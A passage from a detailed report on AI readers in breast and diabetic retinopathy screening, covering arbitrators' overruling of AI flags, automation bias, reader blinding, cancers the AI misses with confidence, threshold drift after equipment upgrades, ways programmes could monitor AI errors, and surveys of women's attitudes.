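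The arbitrators dismissed most of the interval and next-round cancers in both pathways, 30 of 51 in the human pathway and 93 of 124 in the AI pathway, so distrust of the AI can't be the whole explanation. Many of these cancers are faint on the earlier images, whether a human reader or the AI flags them.

The arbitrators also dismissed 24 cancers in the AI pathway that the services had originally found at screening. The AI had flagged 13 of these, which leaves 11 that the AI missed, the human reader flagged and the arbitrators dismissed. The arbitrators also dismissed 26 cancers originally found at screening in the human pathway, so the problem was not specific to AI. But when the AI misses a cancer, screening finds it only if the first reader flags it and the arbitrators agree.

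### Why arbitrators overruled correct flags

In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Most of these cancers were interval (28) or next-round (52). Experts outside the study had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the women:

- In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other place.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
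- In 36, it had marked only the wrong place.

In those 36 cases, the arbitrators correctly judged the marked spot harmless. A recall might still have found the cancer, but only if the tests had gone beyond the marked area. Wrong marks are common with other software too. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the wrong place in 11 of the 27 interval cancers it flagged.

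Earlier mammograms contributed to many of the dismissals. About 70 of the 93 women (75.3%) had an earlier mammogram, compared with 50.5% of all cases arbitrated in the AI pathway. For roughly 46 of those 70, the arbitrators reported that it had changed their decision. Comparing images helps people dismiss false alarms from an AI that analyses only the current ones, because an area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged.

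The arbitrators also couldn't see the score the AI gave each suspicious area. The display showed only boxes, so a mark just above the threshold looked the same as one far above it. False marks may also have made the arbitrators less willing to accept the AI's findings. The cancers on which they overruled the AI had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all cancers. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and most of those surveyed afterwards "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

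A fair judgment of the arbitrators should count both those 93 women and the 2,307 women without cancer whose AI flags they correctly dismissed. Recalling both groups would have meant calling back 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, compared with 4 for each among the women the AI pathway did recall. Services need a better way to pick out the correct flags, and Warren and colleagues suggest showing the scores and training the AI to use earlier images.

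### Distrust or strict selection in Stockholm

The London arbitrators knew that no patient depended on their decisions. In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which the AI read alongside two radiologists, arbitrators decided whether to recall real women, and they could see the AI's scores. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, March 2025) breaks down these decisions by who had flagged the images. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of women flagged.

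| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28.3 |

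Arbitrators were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women they recalled, those flagged only by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer. The arbitrators seem to have trusted the AI too little.

The high yield could also result from strict selection. Arbitrators who recall only the women with the most convincing 5% of images will find cancer in a larger share of those they recall than if they recalled 14% from the same set. So the gap between 22% and 3.4% does not by itself show that the AI's flags deserved more trust.

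Cancers found per flag are a fairer measure, because strictness can only lower that figure. The AI-only flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses, and almost the same number of single-radiologist flags led to 9. Strictness cannot explain this difference, but chance might. If both kinds of flag were equally likely to lead to a diagnosis, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 11. Much of the difference also comes from cancers in situ. *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, a report in Diagnostic Imaging, gives the yields for invasive cancer alone as 13% and 3.07%, or about 11 and 8 women.

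The Stockholm arbitrators were probably too sceptical of flags raised only by the AI. If they had recalled 14.2% of the women with these flags, they would have recalled 182 more. About 6 of those 182 would need to have had cancer to match the yield from the single-radiologist flags. Nobody has published how many of the 1,800 women whose flags were dismissed had cancer, which would settle the question. In London, the AI had correctly marked a cancer in 48 (2%) of the 2,400 women whose flags the arbitrators overruled. The same share in Stockholm would be 36 women. The software, threshold and follow-up were different, and further tests might not have found all these cancers so early, but finding 6 seems plausible.

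The radiologists also gave little weight to the AI when it did not flag an image. They recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, nearly half of all recalls, and found 18 cancers among them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. Those radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, which can make agreement with the AI seem like stronger evidence than it is.

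### Hiding who made the mark

According to AuntMinnie, Dembrower's team offered another explanation for the low recall rate, that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. An experiment in Strasbourg tested this by sometimes hiding whether a mark came from the AI or a human. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each image came with a first reader's marks, which the radiologist could accept, reject or add to before making the final decision. The first reader was the AI for about half the cases and a human for the rest. Marks from both looked the same, and the radiologists knew who the first reader was in only half the cases.

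The radiologists rejected 13 correct marks, all made by the AI. In 6 cases, they did not know the mark was the AI's, so open distrust of AI cannot explain those rejections. The cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, which fits the explanation from Stockholm.

The radiologists were also better at correcting a first reader's mistakes when that reader was the AI rather than a human, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. The difference came mainly from rejecting false alarms. They rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of its marks on harmless masses.

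Knowing whether an AI or a human had read the mammograms first seemed to make the radiologists more critical. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. This difference shows the effect of naming the first reader, whether AI or human, although the abstract attributes it to disclosing that the first reader was an AI. The published test result matches 84 corrections in 440 readings against 60 in 440, and those 880 readings are the whole experiment, including the readings with a human first reader. Cancer was also far more common in the experiment than in screening, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

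### Following an AI that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. The best-known mammography experiment on it is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

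Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a real product should be. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading.

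In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers assess 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with real marks from Lunit's software. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's report on the full paper, quotes the researchers as advising developers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

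The AI may not have caused all of this change. Everyone read without AI first, and readers may have become less inclined to recall women by the second session, which would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. No group read the images twice without AI to rule this out. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cases with missed cancers, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This drop is small compared with the loss of almost half their sensitivity, so they may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

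Double reading offers little protection if both readers see the same AI output. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists double-read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and hold consensus discussions. The radiologists did this first without AI and later with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They also recalled fewer healthy women, 53 instead of 124.

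After seeing the AI's result, the readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. A shared AI result raises the correlation between the two readers in the formula for joint misses, because both become more likely to miss a cancer that the AI misses. The changes were mostly toward normal partly because the test set contained so many cancers. This had made the radiologists quick to recall, and an AI threshold meant for ordinary screening made them less so.

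*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in routine care, on scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. When they disagreed with the AI, follow-up scans more often confirmed their decision to diagnose a clot it had not flagged than their decision to reject one it had flagged.

Showing readers the AI's output can still help overall, even if they miss more of the cancers it fails to mark. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers were better at telling 75 women with cancer from 75 without when they had AI support. Suppose an AI fails to mark 10% of cancers and a reader's sensitivity for those falls by 32 percentage points. The reader would miss 3.2 more of every 100 cancers, but a gain of four points on the other 90% would find 3.6 more.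 Overall detection would rise, but the cancers the AI missed would be much less likely to be found than with an unaided reader.

### What blinding protects

A first reader who records a verdict before seeing any AI output cannot drop a suspicion because the AI has marked nothing. This matters most when the AI is the only other reader, because only the first reader can then catch the cancers it misses. At the rates in the NHS experiment, a reader who had not seen the AI's marks would catch 71 of every 100 cancers the AI missed, compared with 39 for a reader who had. The test was small and included many unusual cases, so the exact figures may not hold in routine screening, but even a much smaller difference would mean more cancers missed by both the AI and the human reader.

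Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it if they can change their verdict afterwards. *AI can mislead radiologists*, a report by AuntMinnieEurope, describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan secretly altered 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When six radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, they followed the altered recommendation in 36.1% of those cases. When they gave their own verdict before seeing the advice, they switched from a correct verdict to the wrong recommendation in 33.9%.

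In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection. The experiment suggests it protects little unless the software also locks that first reading. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, though the experiment had only six readers and half the women in it had cancer.

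A programme can also limit the AI to influencing radiologists in one direction. An alert like PRAIM's safety net, which appears only after a radiologist has judged an image normal, can lead the radiologist to recall a woman but not to clear her.

Human second readers who can see the first reader's verdict seem to copy recalls but not normal verdicts. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which covers 1.1 million English women, an unblinded second reader at a woman's first screen agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a blinded one. When the first reader cleared the woman, the second reader recalled about 2.3% whether blinded or not. In the AI experiments, by contrast, people mostly followed the AI when it found nothing. The English services that used blinding may have differed in other ways, since their first readers also recalled fewer women. *Service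 and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that agreement was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two, which suggests that readers defer to seniority.

Arbitrators cannot be fully blind to the AI, because they have to judge its flags. A service that arbitrates every flag could hide the AI's result when only the human reader has flagged an image. If a service arbitrates only disagreements, hiding the result would not work, because arbitrators could infer from receiving the case that the AI had found nothing.

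### Does an AI partner change the first reader's care?

A blinded reader still knows that an AI will read the same image. No mammography study appears to have measured whether that knowledge makes the reader more or less careful, so the evidence comes from other settings.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had volunteers search blurred, mammogram-like images for a rare letter E among letter Fs. Some worked alone, and others believed that a partner would check the same images. Both groups spent about the same time searching and covered about as much of each image. In another experiment, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching. Each group had about 20 people, enough to detect only a large effect, and the supposed partner was a human, not an AI.

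Tennis is a closer parallel because a machine checks people's work. Since 2006, many tournaments have let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls in matches with and without this review. It found no sign that officials became less accurate overall. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but the difference was not statistically significant.

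The mix of errors did change. On balls that landed up to 20 mm out, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, while wrong "out" calls on balls just inside the line fell by 4.1 percentage points. Officials seem to have become more reluctant to call "out" because a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and overturning it can lead to an argument about whether to replay the point.

An AI second reader could change a radiologist's incentives in a similar way. A radiologist might flag more borderline images, expecting arbitrators to dismiss the false alarms, or clear more of them, expecting the AI to flag any cancer. Clearing more would be the dangerous response because it would do the most harm when the AI also missed the cancer, and a stable overall error rate could hide the change. Radiologists also get feedback much more slowly than tennis officials, who see a mistake on a screen within seconds.

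The British EDITH trial randomises clinic days, so researchers could provide the missing measurement by comparing how often first readers flag an image when the second reader is a person and when it is the AI. If first readers flagged fewer women when paired with the AI, later cancers among the women they cleared would show whether they were also more likely to miss disease.

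## Errors the AI makes with confidence, and how a programme could notice them

An AI can clear a patient with disease because it gives visible disease a low score, because it is not designed to detect that disease, or because new machines or different patients have made its threshold unsuitable. A programme can notice some of these failures within weeks, but others only after years.

### Visible cancers with low scores

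Researchers in Korea ran Lunit's software on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. The software failed to mark the right place for 154 of the cancers (14%). Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* reports that three radiologists who did not know which cancers the AI had missed judged 95 of the 154 (61.7%) clear enough to act on. The researchers attributed 56 of these 95 misses to dense breast tissue, 22 to a position outside the main area of breast tissue, 12 to subtle distortions and 5 to faint calcium deposits.

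In one of the missed cases, a 42-year-old woman without symptoms had an 11 mm, grade III invasive cancer. Her mammogram showed an irregular mass with spiky edges, which all three radiologists called suspicious, but the AI's score was too low to produce a mark.

On average, the missed cancers were smaller and lower-grade than the others. The AI missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which are hormone-sensitive and often slow-growing, but also 14.5% of triple-negative cancers.

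RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* quotes one of the researchers, Sung Eun Song, as saying that radiologists also missed about a third of the cancers the AI missed. A human reader would therefore have caught about two-thirds of them, close to the 71% that NHS readers caught without AI in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Song recommends looking at the AI's output first and then re-examining the areas where it tends to fail. The NHS experiment is a reason to read the images before looking at the AI's output, because readers who saw the AI's marks found far fewer of the cancers it had missed.

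A Norwegian review makes the AI's misses look more excusable. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, four radiologists re-examined 24 screen-detected cancers that Transpara had scored from 1 to 7. Although they knew every woman had cancer, they rated only five of the mammograms suspicious, 14 probably benign and five normal. When they compared the images with earlier mammograms, they found that 14 of the cancers were new and another five had been developing. The original radiologists may have recalled many of these women because something had changed since the last visit, as with the low-scoring cancers in the Danish programme.

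Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, tested an older version of the same software in Malmö. The software gave 7 of 68 screen-detected cancers a score of 5 or less. Three radiologists judged six of the seven clearly visible, and six had the star-shaped outline that is a classic sign of cancer. Three were slow-growing tumours of 7 mm or less, but three others measured 20 mm. Lång and colleagues could not explain why the software had missed them.

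The cancers AI misses do not always share a recognisable feature. An NHS service in Birmingham ran the Mia software silently alongside its human readers for eight months. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, report that the AI did not flag 20 of the 78 cancers the service found. Those 20 varied in size, appearance and type, so sending one kind of image to a second person would not have caught them all.

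Many studies give less detail than this. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, includes one study in which the AI cleared nine cancers among 17,896 examinations, with no description of them.

### Visible cancers that people missed

Human readers also clear women whose cancers are visible in hindsight. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* classified 148 interval cancers by probable cause, and *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* did the same for 46. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* reviewed the earlier mammograms of 207 cancers.

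| Missed by | Cancers reviewed | Visible in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Korea | 154 | 62% clear enough to act on |
| AI, Malmö | 7 | 6 clearly visible |
| AI, Norway | 24 | 5 suspicious |
| People, 148 interval cancers | 148 | 17% reading errors, another 26% subtle but enough to act on |
| People, tomosynthesis | 46 | 17% clearly missed, another 22% with subtle but significant signs |
| People, earlier mammograms | 207 | 32.8%, including subtle signs |

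The higher percentages for AI do not mean that its misses are more obvious. Radiologists had found all the cancers in the Malmö and Norwegian rows at screening, so they had already seen something on the image, whereas many interval cancers did not appear on the earlier mammogram.

The 26 disputed cancers that van Winkel and colleagues examined allow a fairer comparison. Fourteen radiologists rated all of them. They considered cancer very likely in 32.5% of their readings of the cancers people had missed, and in 19.5% of their readings of those the AI had missed. With so few cases the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the cancers AI misses are more obvious than those people miss.

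Two readers can flag almost the same number of cancers but miss different ones. In *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which used a larger dataset of 194,145 British examinations, the AI flagged 1,475 of 1,718 screen-detected cancers and 93 of 293 interval cancers, 1,568 in total. The first human reader flagged 1,560 of the screen-detected cancers and 21 of the interval cancers, 1,581 in total. With AI as the second reader, the women with the 243 screen-detected cancers it missed would have depended entirely on the first reader.

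The AI is a good check on the human reader's worst mistakes. In the study of 148 interval cancers, it flagged 90% of the images on which radiologists had made a clear reading error. It marked the right spot less often, in 35% to 68% of the visible cancers depending on the type, so arbitrators might still dismiss some of these flags.

### Retinal disease scored as normal

One detailed review of AI misses in eye screening appears reassuring. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a programme in which general practitioners used software called NaIA-RD to help them decide on referrals. Among 22,962 screenings, the doctors referred 180 that the software had not proposed to refer. Specialist graders found no retinopathy in 150 of these, moderate retinopathy in two and severe retinopathy in one. An ophthalmologist who re-examined the photographs from the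 severe case found no sign of disease.

This method finds a miss only if the general practitioner disagreed with the software, so disease that both missed would not be among the 180. These doctors were a weak check. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases that the software had marked for referral and the doctors had graded as mild, and agreed with the software in 306.

Other software has missed dangerous disease. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* tested a tool that counts red lesions, set so that a single lesion triggered a flag. Of the 967 eyes tested, it still cleared 18 that had retinopathy. One had severe disease with a large haemorrhage at the optic disc, and another had active proliferative disease. The tool already flagged almost half of the people without retinopathy at that setting, so lowering the threshold was not an option.

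A human second reader would not have caught every error the AI made. In *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, trained graders, ophthalmologists and an AI assessed the same 300 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and all three consistently misjudged six diseased eyes. Macular oedema was the most common reason the graders and ophthalmologists missed disease.

Some developers accept that their software will miss mild disease. The software in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* detected 59.5% of people with any retinopathy. The researchers argue that people with mild disease stay in the yearly programme, where a later photograph can show whether it has progressed, but the study did not measure whether any patient was harmed.

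### Diseases the software does not look for

An AI can also do its task perfectly and still give a sick patient a normal result. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* explains that LumineticsCore diagnoses only diabetic retinopathy and macular oedema. A patient with glaucoma but no significant retinopathy would be told to come back in 12 months. An accuracy trial would count that result as correct, so the software's sensitivity does not reflect such cases.

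Some products screen for more than diabetic retinopathy. RetinaLyze also screens for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, according to *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*. Each added disease brings its own false alarms and needs its own evidence.

It is hard to tell how much patients lose when no person looks at the photograph. A human grader checking for retinopathy might also notice an abnormal optic nerve. But in the study of 300 photographs, even people looking for glaucoma missed cases, most often because the optic disc was only borderline abnormal. Graders checking for retinopathy would probably find fewer cases.

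The photographs also limit what any reader, human or AI, can find, because the two images per eye that IDx-DR uses show only part of the retina. *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients* checked its results against photographs that reached the far edge of the retina. Only one of 54 patients had more severe retinopathy on the wider images, because of a haemorrhage near the edge. That is encouraging, but 54 patients are too few to rule out an occasional serious finding outside the frame.

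### Images the AI cannot read

The Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested rejects mammograms with implants, non-standard views or images below a minimum size. In the live part of their study, they left out 1,612 of 10,878 examinations for these and other reasons. In Aberdeen, Mia accepted only examinations with exactly one image of each of the four standard views.

When the AI refuses to read an image, the failure is safe if the image then goes to a second person, so a service needs a reliable way to tell its readers which images the AI has refused. Kelly and colleagues found that eight of the nine British services they interviewed still used paper to show which reading step came next. They also found that the national computer system could not automatically record an AI's result.

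In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, EyeArt failed to give a positive result for 18 of 207 diseased eyes. For 11 of the 18, it reported that it could not grade the photographs, which would lead a clinic to refer the patient, so only seven were false all-clears. The Indian product and the MONA system described earlier issued results for many photographs that human graders had found unusable, which is more dangerous than reporting that they could not be graded.

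### When machines and patients change

In the live run in London, outdated thresholds made the AI flag far too many women. The run covered 9,266 examinations at 12 screening sites over about two months. Kelly and colleagues had planned to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks they reviewed it and reset the thresholds.

| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
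|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The new threshold brought the first service exactly to the limit. At the second service, the AI still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did, so one correction was not enough.

The AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well in the live run as it had on the older images. In both, a breast with cancer had a 98% chance of getting a higher score than a healthy one. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold but kept their order. This conclusion rests on only 73 cancers, all found at screening, so a moderate loss of sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

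Newer mammography machines may explain much of the shift, since the AI had also flagged far more women in stored images from the newer of two Hologic models. Upgrading the software on existing machines can also change how many women the AI flags. In stored examinations from Aberdeen, Mia flagged 47.7% of women at the threshold its manufacturer originally supplied. The manufacturer calculated a new threshold for the site, but an upgrade to the mammography machines' software then roughly tripled Mia's monthly recall rate, from 8–13% to 24–39%. Mia itself did not change, and the upgrade had no obvious effect on the human readers.

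De Vries and colleagues therefore paused all changes to the machines during their live study at the same centre. The manufacturer recommended recalculating the thresholds before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used the thresholds from the older images. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, slightly more than the 13.0% in the earlier data. The study postponed upgrades for seven months, but a permanent programme will eventually need them.

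### Why false alarms show first

A jump in false alarms is hard to overlook because it gives arbitrators far more work. A change that lowered all scores would also be noticeable, since the AI would flag too few women. A change that lowered the scores of some cancers but not those of healthy women would be harder to notice.

Suppose an AI flags 650 of every 10,000 women, including 60 with cancer. An upgrade then makes it miss 15 of those 60, so it flags 635 women. Chance alone often moves the total by 25 or more, so nobody watching the recall rate would notice that the AI was missing a quarter of the cancers it used to flag. The cancers that the human reader also missed would appear as interval cancers over the next two or three years, or at the next screening visit.

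A programme with one human reader can notice these errors earlier. If that reader catches ten of the 15 cancers the AI did not flag, the programme can count them within weeks of the biopsies. This costs almost nothing, and the silent run in Birmingham produced such a count, with the AI missing 20 of 78 cancers. But the count is imprecise over short periods. With 78 cancers, the AI's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 36%. The count also depends on the first reader not having seen the AI's result, because a reader who follows the AI will not find the cancers it missed. Autonomous software has no human reader to compare it with, so a programme using it cannot make this count.

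### Rechecking a random sample

A programme could have a second person read a random sample of the images that the first reader and the AI both cleared. Random selection matters because the AI's confident errors do not have borderline scores that would flag them.

In breast screening, rechecking a sample of mammograms would find very few missed cancers. In the Stockholm trial, the second radiologist found eight cancers that the first radiologist and the AI had both missed, or one for every 6,900 women. If a programme screened 100,000 women a year and rechecked 10,000 of their mammograms (10%), the extra reader would spend about 70 hours and find one or two such cancers. If the AI became twice as likely to cause such misses, the reader might find three, an increase that would look like chance.

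Sampling works much better in retinal screening because the disease is more common. In the earlier example based on the IDx-DR trial, the software cleared 829 of every 1,000 people, 13 of whom had disease. If a programme screened 100,000 people and rechecked a tenth of those cleared, it would look at about 8,300 sets of photographs and find missed disease in around 130. It could tell fairly soon if that number doubled.

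England already rechecks a sample of the retinal photographs that human graders pass as normal. No breast programme appears to have tested this kind of recheck with an AI second reader. Breast programmes could instead add a second human reader for women in whom the AI fails more often, such as those with dense breasts, but this protects only against known weaknesses.

### Rerunning a test set after every update

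A programme can find faults in new software before any patient depends on it by testing the software on a fixed set of stored images with known outcomes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an old and a new version of one product on screening examinations that included 737 screen-detected cancers. The old version gave a high-risk score to 642 of these cancers, and the new version gave one to 689. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the update made no difference for interval cancers, and the researchers said the net benefit of using AI in practice was still unknown.

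Even with a net gain of 47 cancers, there could be some that the old version scored highly and the new one did not. A programme should therefore compare the two versions cancer by cancer and have radiologists look at any that only the old version scored highly. Once the collection exists, this is cheap and quick.

Stored images cannot reveal a change in the machines that take new ones. De Vries and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the use of realistic breast phantoms, physical models that staff could X-ray before and after an upgrade to see whether the AI's scores had changed. A phantom could reveal a general shift in scores, but it would contain only the abnormalities its makers had thought to include.

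If the test shows a shift, the programme needs a new threshold, and choosing one takes a lot of data. Warren and colleagues report that Google used 10,000 examinations from each screening centre to choose its thresholds and said it would do the same before introducing the system at any NHS centre. After an upgrade, a centre would have to wait for enough new images, or use a provisional threshold and correct it later, as Kelly and colleagues did.

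### A second, different AI

A programme could also have another company's software check the first, which would help if the two products missed different cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the top 10% of scores contained 93% of screen-detected cancers and 38% of interval cancers. For a different product, tested on almost the same examinations from one make of machine, the figures were 92% and 45%. These overall figures cannot show whether the two products missed cancers in the same women or in largely different ones. Researchers could find out by comparing the two products' scores for each cancer.

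Two AI products may make many of the same errors. In the experiment with real and synthetic images, the AI models' errors overlapped far more with one another's than with people's. A change of mammography machine could also disrupt both products at once, but if it affected them differently, a sudden rise in disagreements between them would be a useful warning.

The choice of product matters too. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* tested the systems on photographs from a handheld camera and found sensitivities from 13.3% to 96.7% and specificities from 20% to 100%. The study was not designed to test one system as a check on another, but some of these systems would add mostly noise as second readers.

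The main drawback of checking one AI with another would be extra flags. If two products each flagged 6% of women and agreed on half of them, 9% would go to arbitration. A programme could limit this by having the second AI flag only the women it scored highest. Eisemann and colleagues describe a safety net of this kind in Germany, although it checked human readers rather than another AI. No screening programme appears to have tested one AI as a routine check on another.

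### Outputs that signal uncertainty

Some developers want the software to indicate when its result is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a study of this idea that researchers presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. Their system puts each mammogram into one of three zones. It treats the AI's positive result as reliable in one zone and its negative result as reliable in another. In the third, radiologists are told to rely on their own judgement.

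Radiologists' average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 95% with the three zones. Specificity did not differ significantly. Without AI, 66.4% of the women whom radiologists cleared were free of cancer, compared with 94.6% with the three zones. In ordinary screening that figure is above 99%, so the test must have contained a very high proportion of cancers. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said the system still needs larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

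Flagging uncertain results suits readers who trust the AI too much, because it shows them when to ignore it. It is less promising for confident errors. If the software bases its uncertainty on how close a score is to the threshold, it will class a cancer with a very low score as a reliable negative, giving radiologists even more reason to dismiss what they saw. Catching such cases requires another warning sign, such as an image unlike those the software was trained on. The workload depends on how many images are flagged as uncertain, since each needs a person's full attention.

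### Audits of interval cancers

In an interval cancer audit, reviewers re-examine the last mammogram of each woman diagnosed with cancer after a normal result to see whether the cancer was visible. The audit includes women whom both the human reader and the AI cleared, while a count of cancers found only by the human leaves them out. European guidelines have provided categories for such reviews since 2005, so breast programmes would not have to invent the method.

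If a programme keeps the AI's original scores, the audit can also show what to fix. If the AI flagged a cancer and the arbitrators dismissed it, the problem is with arbitration. A cancer that scored just below the threshold is a reason to lower the threshold. If a clearly visible cancer scored far below it, the developer has to improve the software, or the programme has to send similar images to a second human reader.

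In the tomosynthesis review of 46 interval cancers, the AI had given 17 the top score of 10 and 19 a score of 1 to 7. Reviewers found no sign of cancer on the earlier images in 12 of those 19, which leaves seven that might count as confident errors. Expert review also keeps a programme from giving the AI too much credit. In the Norwegian review of marked images, 120 interval cancers had the top score and the AI had marked the right place in 93, but reviewers considered the signs obvious or significant in only 25 of those 93.

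These reviews take a lot of work. The Norwegian one needed four radiologists and two secretaries. The reviews also examined cancers that followed reading by people, and no programme appears to have published an equivalent audit since replacing a reader with AI.

The greatest drawback of counting interval cancers is the delay. At the rate in the study by Kelly and colleagues, a British service that screens 25,000 women a year would have about 70 interval cancers among the women screened in any one year, and these would appear over more than three years. Seventy cases are far too few to reveal a fault affecting one cancer in 200, so services using the same product would have to pool their cases. They would also have to record which version of the software had read each image. In the German study, three updates changed the AI models within 20 months, so a programme could well be using a new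 version before it had counted the interval cancers from the old one.

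## What patients, professions and regulators accept

A programme can replace a human reader with AI only if its rules allow this, people keep attending screening, and it is clear who is responsible for a missed cancer. All three depend largely on whether a person still looks at every image.

### What women say about AI reading their mammograms

*Women's attitudes and perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence* (Holen, Martiniussen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey sent to all 84,543 women invited to Norwegian breast screening over 11 weeks in 2022. Of the 8,355 who replied (10%), 64.0% said they would join a study in which AI supported the radiologists' decisions, and 54.9% one in which AI did triage. Respondents' preferred arrangement was one radiologist with AI.

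Three other surveys asked about AI used both with and without a radiologist. RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography* reports a survey of American patients. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports one from a clinic for people with breast symptoms. A review, *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2021 survey in which Pesapane's team questioned women in a screening programme.

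| People surveyed | AI beside a radiologist | AI without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 518 American mammography patients | 71% preferred AI as a second reader | Under 5% were comfortable with it |
| 1,534 patients at a symptomatic clinic | 61% agreed to it | 67% disagreed with it |
| Women in a screening programme | 77% wanted AI at least as a second reader | 94% wanted a radiologist always to read the images |

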